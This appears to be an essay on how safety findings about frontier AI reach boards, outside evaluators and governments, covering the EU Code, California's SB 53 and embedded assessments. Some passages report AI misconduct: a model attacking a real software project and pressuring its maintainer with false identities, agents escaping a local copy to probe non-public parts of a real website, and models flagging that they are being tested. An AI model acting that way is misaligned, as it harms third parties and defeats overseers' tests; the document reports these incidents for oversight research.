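At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve the safety case before a model's broad release, so it has to reach a decision, which neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust normally has to do. The councils named in Google DeepMind's framework in early 2025 included an AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Their members may know far more about the models than outsiders such as a retired general or a pharmaceutical executive, but they work for the company that wants to release those models. The nearest independent directors sit on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and also oversee its vast advertising business.

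### GPT-4 in India

A well-documented case from 2022 shows how a company can bypass a safety body, and how a board can hear of it too late. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release. The next year, Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on its Bing search engine in India without waiting for that board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation.

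OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an employee told one of the independent directors about it after a board meeting. Madhyamam identifies the director as Tasha McCauley. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test. How much he knew is unclear, since Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time.

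In a second episode, in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey.

The companies dispute parts of this story. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", which may well be true of the first tests. It later denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. Windows Central noted that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about Altman. According to Fortune (2024), a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023 to a loss of trust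 and concluded that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave a sensible assessment of the Indian test when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company came to trial in May 2026. She testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition for the same case that Altman had wrongly claimed the company's lawyers had exempted a new model from the safety board's review, AI Directory reported. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but Musk had claimed that OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not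 settle what Altman told colleagues about safety reviews.

The joint board could not enforce its review once Microsoft had the model and wanted to test it, and OpenAI's directors could not question the test because they did not know about it. Even the power to dismiss a chief executive proved weak. The directors fired Altman but failed to win over the executives and employees, and he returned within days.

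### Directors' duties and the EU Code

Company law requires directors to make some effort to learn about serious risks. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe them duties of care and loyalty. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to the board's attention, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after three people died from contaminated products. The complaint described a board with no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

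A frontier developer whose board never asked about dangerous capabilities could face a similar claim. But a shareholder has to show bad faith, which is very hard if the directors had some reporting system, and usually sues only after the harm. The public cannot bring the claim. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Again, only shareholders can enforce this duty, and neither duty specifies what directors must do about a worrying test result.

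The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes into more detail. Its signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, at every level of the company. There are four roles:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces these risks. A board committee or another suitable independent body can do this.
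- **Ownership** means managing the risks. It can go to the executives who run research or product development, the very people with launches to protect.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping those executives and keeping watch on them. A chief risk officer could have this job, but not an executive who also runs the business activities that create the risk.
- **Assurance** means checking whether the whole system works and reporting the answer to the overseeing body. This suits a head of internal audit.

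METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, pairs this division with commitments to provide enough resources to the people responsible and to promote a healthy risk culture.

The third role is the most useful addition to ordinary directors' duties. Delaware law lets a board rely in good faith on reports from the executive in charge of the launch. Under the Code, someone else in senior management should also be watching. The Code also gives a regulator a reason to ask who that person is before anything has gone wrong, when a shareholder would have no case. But it assigns responsibility for a process, and a board committee can oversee that process conscientiously without ever having to decide whether a particular model should be released.

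OpenAI has published little detail about its arrangements. The Frontier Governance Framework gives the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". It does not identify which executives own the risk, who monitors them or who provides assurance, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how the company governs releases. The document is a public summary of what OpenAI prepares for the EU, and the full version may name these people. An employee with a worrying result would need to know who they are, as would a director of the Irish subsidiary trying to find out whether a model trained elsewhere was safe.

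### The case for internal audit

Boards depend heavily on executives for information, so many large companies set up an internal audit function. The auditors are employees, but their head reports to a committee of the board. If the committee also controls that person's appointment, pay and dismissal, an executive cannot easily suppress an unwelcome report. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function but does not require the auditors to look at evaluations of AI models.

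Auditors at a frontier developer could pick a sample of test results and check whether each one reached the person named in the safety framework, whether that person made a decision and whether anyone carried it out. They would not need to rerun the virology tests. They might have noticed sooner that Anthropic's filters were off in its contractors' chats, a fault that lasted eleven months and took no expertise in biology to recognise. An auditor with access to the joint safety board's records could have told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that two of the three additions to GPT-4 lacked approval, so the directors would not have had to rely on a conversation after a meeting.

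Outsiders can do some of this work. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that serious or unresolved concerns from outside evaluators go to the board, or to a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. An annual audit can miss a great deal when companies release new models every few weeks, whereas internal auditors are there all the time.

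Internal audit has its own weaknesses. The auditors may hold shares in the company and want careers there. Few people understand both auditing and dangerous capability evaluations, and the evaluation teams compete to hire them. Auditors are much better at checking whether staff followed a procedure than whether the procedure was any good. For example, Anthropic's rules set no deadline for deciding whether it had met its automated-research threshold, so auditors could have confirmed that the company followed those rules throughout the months before it declared that it had met the threshold.

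Auditors normally have no power to stop a model. If they discover that an executive has ignored a finding, they can report it to the board committee, which can act or wait for its next meeting. A board could require the committee to give a written decision within, say, ten days, with the release suspended until then. This would delay some launches over concerns that turned out to be minor, and the committee would need staff who could judge the evidence in that time.

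## Outside evaluators and where their findings go

Outside evaluators have no launch to protect, so they can tell a board things that its executives may prefer to leave out. But they work under an agreement with the developer that determines what they can examine, who sees their results and how much the public learns. They cannot stop a model themselves, so what happens to a finding depends on who at the company reads their report and whether that person has to respond.

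### The ordinary arrangement

Developers have mostly brought in outside evaluators shortly before releasing a model. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. Each group uses its own methods to judge a particular capability. For GPT-5, they looked at hacking, planning laboratory work, deception and working alone on long tasks. Evaluators typically work remotely, sending the model tasks and reading its answers, and see little of the company itself.

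Outside evaluators also accept confidentiality terms. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when METR will test it or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. A METR researcher who sees an alarming result may therefore be unable to discuss it with most colleagues. Developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models without such rules, but the rules make an evaluator's silence hard to interpret. It could mean that the evaluator found nothing, found something it cannot disclose, or never had access.

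After the tests, the evaluator reports to the developer in private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report, asked it to approve the use of non-public facts, and then published its own report. The companies could withhold facts, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole.

When evaluators test a single model, the developer often writes the public summary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, but OpenAI itself decides what is relevant.

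The companies' safety frameworks specify little about what should happen between the private report and the public one. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says "when available and feasible". These phrases let each company decide whether to commission a test and don't oblige anyone to answer the evaluator afterwards.

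Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to an exception, because the reviewers' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they decide. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, and METR promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. This was a real exchange between a reviewer and a company, but it took place after Anthropic had published its report.

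Late testing is a more general problem. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Staff may use a model for a long time before release, and some of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and controls, which a remote tester cannot see. The company has also usually planned the launch by the time the evaluator has a result, so acting on bad news costs more than it would have a month earlier.

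### Two pilots inside the companies

An embedded assessment is meant to deal with these problems by letting an outside evaluator's staff use a developer's systems, talk to its people and read its documents, much as an employee could. Two small trials of the idea took place in 2026, before any company made a standing commitment to it.

In the first, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks in March trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One left part of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, and some METR staff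 received a redacted version, according to METR (2026). More detailed findings came out in May.

Anthropic responded quickly, but METR's public account does not describe any formal process that would have applied if the company had refused. Anthropic also had good reasons to make this repair, which delayed no product and improved a system it relies on. The pilot is weak evidence of what a developer would do if fixing a problem meant postponing a launch.

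The second trial followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked on site at OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to two more visits to clarify questions and address gaps in earlier versions of their report.

The outside evaluators had much less access than an OpenAI employee would. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The team was also too small to read all the material, so it handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report describes the access limits and how important the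 redactions were, which helps readers decide how far to trust it.

In both cases, the developer invited the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect a favourable result. OpenAI invited evaluators after a serious incident, which is some evidence against this, but the public already knew by then that something had gone wrong.

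### Where a serious finding could go

Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for handling findings that call for more than a published report. The least demanding is to have no formal procedure, which appears to have been the case in METR's pilot at Anthropic. Evaluators tell the developer what they found, and the developer deals with it through its usual processes. This makes it easier to get companies to take part. But an important result may never reach anyone senior, and evaluators who think the response is inadequate have no agreed channel for objecting.

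A developer could instead make a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. The findings would then be less likely to stay with the team whose work the evaluators criticised. The change would also be modest, since several companies already have someone suitable. But this person works for the developer, may have reasons to play down a difficult result, and may lack the authority to insist on an expensive remedy.

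Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns past that employee to the board or another oversight body, which may be able to order a response if management does nothing. However, someone must first define "serious" and "unresolved", which Charnock and colleagues leave to others. Evaluators who leave after a short review may also not find out that the company ignored them until they return for the next one.

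The last option is for the evaluator to write a tailored, largely unredacted report for a government body in a case such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The agreement with the developer could specify beforehand which body would receive the report, what would trigger it and what the evaluator would still have to leave out. A government may be able to investigate and require changes even if the company disputes the finding. The objection is that developers would face greater legal and reputational risk and might stop inviting evaluators.

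Charnock and colleagues recommend using the last three in sequence. A significant finding would go to the named employee, a particularly serious or unresolved one to the oversight body, and an exceptional one to government. They want developers to adopt the first two steps now. They treat the government step as a high-priority addition, because it would be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary. Developers would also publish which recommendations they accept, a plan and timeline for carrying them out, and their reasons for declining any others.

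This would be a clear improvement on a report that nobody has to answer, because a named employee would have to review the finding. But the proposal sets no deadline for the employee's response, so an evaluator could wait a long time before knowing whether a concern counted as unresolved. A deadline of, say, two weeks would fix this without requiring anyone to agree with the evaluator.

The oversight bodies also differ more than the proposal suggests. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot, so an evaluator at Anthropic would do better to take findings to the board.

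Fear of losing voluntary access is a fair reason to delay the government step, because evaluators can't find anything without access. It is a weaker reason to leave the step out of agreements with companies that have already publicly promised access. A company that withdrew its promise because evaluators might report an imminent threat would at least have to explain why.

### The standing arrangements of autumn 2026

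In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with continuing access, and Altman then promised evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. The two companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei had earlier proposed letting developers remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings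 that were merely unfavourable.

A company whose product is its research can classify much of its information as "commercially sensitive." METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to the assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, because helping competitors move faster could itself increase the danger, but it leaves outsiders with METR's conclusions and without most of the best evidence for them.

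METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions also did not suppress METR's doubts about the automated-research threshold. METR made them public the same day in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The sequence does not establish that METR's review prompted the disclosure, and Anthropic had no published obligation to answer the review.

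Anthropic has likened METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside the largest banks. Their access may well be similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can publish its findings and try to persuade.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The company had already set out principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

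Delaying publication is sensible when a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit. Security researchers have long given software companies time to repair a flaw, and many set a fixed period, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has finished. This puts pressure on the company, which would disappear if the company could keep extending the deadline.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most informative account of the terms of its work with an AI developer in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each reviewer beforehand and decides whether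 to grant requests for more access. OpenAI also supplies the computing power and equipment, but Transluce takes no payment from the company.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets Transluce's complete findings, without redactions or edits by management. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to OpenAI's contact person and can then go to executives and the committee. Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly.

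That matters most for models still inside the company, because Transluce may not publish any results about them. A disturbing result about such a model could reach only OpenAI's staff and the committee. Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to reply to a finding or decide anything by a certain date. If the committee did nothing, Transluce could report publicly that restrictions had affected its conclusions, but not what it had found.

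Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly as essential to the agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had used that right by December 4 to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not determine whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

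The critics have a good case that the pilot is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than employee-level access, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to deliver what Altman promised.

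OpenAI's four evaluators are looking at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and METR's November work at Anthropic concerned the pace of AI research, so neither company's programme is mainly about dangerous capabilities. If a model were unusually good at designing a pathogen, a specialist evaluator such as SecureBio would be the most likely to discover it. SecureBio also works with Anthropic, which gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

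Publishing a detailed biology result could itself be dangerous, so there is a case for limiting what SecureBio can say in public. But those limits make private reporting more important. If the evaluator cannot publish a finding, someone inside the company or in government needs to be obliged to deal with it.

### Government testers

A finding that starts with government testers is already outside the company, and these testers have security clearances and can handle material that no nonprofit should hold. But they have mostly worked with developers on terms much like those of private evaluators.

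CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, was called the US AI Safety Institute when it announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute said it planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement included no requirement that the companies act on that feedback, or that the institute pass a worrying result to an agency that could order a change.

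Feedback can still work well. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. As with METR's discovery at Anthropic, the company had a specific fault to fix and good reason to fix it. A finding that a model is too capable for its safeguards is harder to act on, because there may be no fault to fix and the remedy may be to wait.

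The UK institute is in a similar position. When the UK Government set it up in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator, and the institute has relied on developers to give it models, which they can refuse to do. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The decision led to fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models. A government that learns about dangerous capabilities through voluntary tests can lose that source of information when a single company stops taking part.

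A test the UK institute ran in July 2026 gives some idea of how long a finding can take to reach the public. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards off. The model took hostile action against a real software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

In October, the institute published its inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

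The detailed public accounts appeared about three months after the test. Careful replays take time, and a hurried report might have missed the result about real targets. But Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, in September, so people outside the two organisations got the full evidence too late to use it in judging that release. The institute was also in the awkward position of reporting on the failure of its own test as well as on the model's behaviour.

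### Disclosure without a duty

Small private evaluators have sometimes been quicker to publish their own failures. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave several AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, for answers that did not exist, and tried to get into non-public parts of the site. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real site.

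On November 13, both organisations published accounts. Trajectory described its own mistakes in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get informed consent before a test that could affect someone else, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that nobody had suffered harm and no regulator had required either organisation to publish.

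Neely argues that reports like these can serve the purpose of regulation before regulation exists, much as nineteenth-century insurers paid for ship inspections because they needed to know which ships would sink. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect, but thinks each stayed honest because it knew the other would publish.

That explanation is plausible, but it limits what the example shows about other cases. Epoch owned the website, so it had its own evidence of what the agents had done and its own reasons to write about it. When an evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement discovers that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, only the evaluator and the developer have a record of the test, so there is no third party like Epoch to report it.

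## Laws and agreements that send capability findings to governments

A law can require developers to report their test results to a government before anyone is harmed. The United States had such a rule for just under fifteen months.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) had to report to the federal government and include the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. Until NIST published guidance on testing, the order itself listed the subjects, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

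A company therefore had to report an alarming result even if it never released the model. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls "essentially a national framework", created without federal action.

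The California law and the EU's rules mostly tie reporting to events with an obvious date, such as a release or the end of a quarter. Neither requires a separate notice when a model crosses a capability threshold. New York and Illinois largely copied California's law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

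The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. A company could therefore owe this notice before training ends, which makes it the earliest of the current duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the computing threshold, but it need not include any test results. The provider may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, so any evidence about capabilities in the notice will usually be reassuring.

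The notice also becomes a weaker sign of danger as more models qualify. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. That spring, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review.

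These rules have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed other parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

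Test results reach the AI Office mainly through the Code of Practice. Signatories send the Office a framework describing their general approach and a Model Report on each model they release. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code opened for signature in 2025. A provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company's framework to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must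 then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The estimate is an unusual requirement, and a useful one because it gives the AI Office a forecast of the next serious capability finding. A company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. If a developer expects to reach the next biology tier in the spring, officials can at least ask about it then.

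In its Model Report, a signatory must include all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks and describe how it ran and scored each test. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the scores for themselves. The signatory must compare the risk with and without its safeguards, explain in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and list the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality terms allow.

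The AI Office receives far more than any American state does. It gets the company's report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead with the release but can leave out the full test results, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

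Suppose a signatory's unreleased model reaches a new risk tier in March, and the company plans to launch it in July. Under the Code, the company may continue developing the model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The company can do all of this without telling the AI Office, which may first learn of the result from the Model Report in July. The Office would learn sooner if the company changed its framework because of the finding, since framework updates also go to the AI Office within five business days.

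If the model is already on the market, the company must update its Model Report when a new result gives it reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has become materially weaker. It should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and send it to the AI Office within a strict limit of five business days, which starts only when the company confirms that the update is ready. For its most capable models, a signatory also sends an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, is similarly safe to an accepted one, or will have a more capable successor within a month.

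Models that only the company's staff use are the hardest case. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Code covers some of this risk. The Code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use, and a Model Report has to explain how the model contributes to developing other models, but the report is due only when a model goes on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the Code only "hints at" internal deployment, whereas California's law mentions internal use explicitly.

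Under the Commission's FAQ, even an unreleased model counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot could arguably meet that description, but one that only runs research experiments probably would not. The guidelines behind the FAQ are not legally binding.

### California

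The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties to report capabilities apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

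The revenue test exempts start-ups with little money, but it can also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell. Such a company could train one of the most capable models in the world without having to give California a framework or any summary of the risks. If it released the model, it would have to publish a basic report on details such as supported languages and intended uses, but not its assessments of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review these definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature.

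A large developer has to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, how it tests for them and how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. But a company has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. This turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. It also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague, to reduce the risk of a violation.

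A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It could therefore raise a threshold just before a model reached it and explain the decision to the public a month later.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public reporting with the EU's system, in which companies report directly to regulators. Publication allows independent scientists to criticise a weak test, but it makes some findings harder to report in full. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,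 public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state.

For a finding about biological weapons, the details a company can properly withhold may be the ones an official most needs. The EU avoids this by separating the unredacted report from the public summary. California also has a confidential channel, but it covers only internal use.

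### What California's internal-use summaries can leave out

Every large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months unless the company informs the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." Companies submit them through a secure portal, which Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts alongside the channel for reporting incidents. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need to see them.

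This is the only provision in SB 53 under which a government office regularly receives information about models the public cannot use, and it is very short. The law lists the subjects a company must cover in its transparency report, but has no such list for the internal-use summary. A company could apparently omit the model's name, its test scores, the date of the worrying result, the number of staff with access and any disagreement among its experts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what companies should disclose about models the public cannot use.

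The office receives a summary of the assessments that a company has made, so the company does not have to include a result that nobody has yet turned into an assessment. A company could not simply stop assessing its internal models, because it must follow its framework, which has to describe how it assesses them. But it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to do so.

The summary must cover a risk only if it results from internal use and is catastrophic, meaning it could cause mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. If a model could guide novices through making a pathogen, the company might conclude that its vetted staff would never misuse it, and leave the biology result out of the summary because the danger would arise only after release. Delaney and colleagues consider reporting on insider threats to be one of the weakest areas of current industry practice.

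A model can also go from first internal use to public announcement in less than three months. Delaney and colleagues note that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7. A company that sent a summary in mid-February would not have to send another until mid-May, so it could begin using a model with exceptional hacking ability and announce it before the state learned of it through these summaries.

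The strongest protection against a misleading summary is a separate rule that bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A summary that described the risk as low but left out a result suggesting otherwise might well break this rule. But the state would have to learn about the missing result before it could enforce the rule, probably from an employee or an outside evaluator.

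There are two good proposals for fixing this. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover the risks of the model acting on its own and of employees misusing or stealing it, and companies would send the part about employees to regulators in confidence. Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures, including benchmark scores, how long models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest reporting the scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

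Developers may object that such reports would reveal their research strategy, or that news of rapid progress at one company would push others to go faster. These are sound reasons not to publish everything, but they are much weaker reasons not to send a confidential report to an office that already restricts access to such documents. Of the two ideas, reporting when internal use begins would help more, because even a thorough quarterly report is of little use if it arrives after the model's release.

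### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

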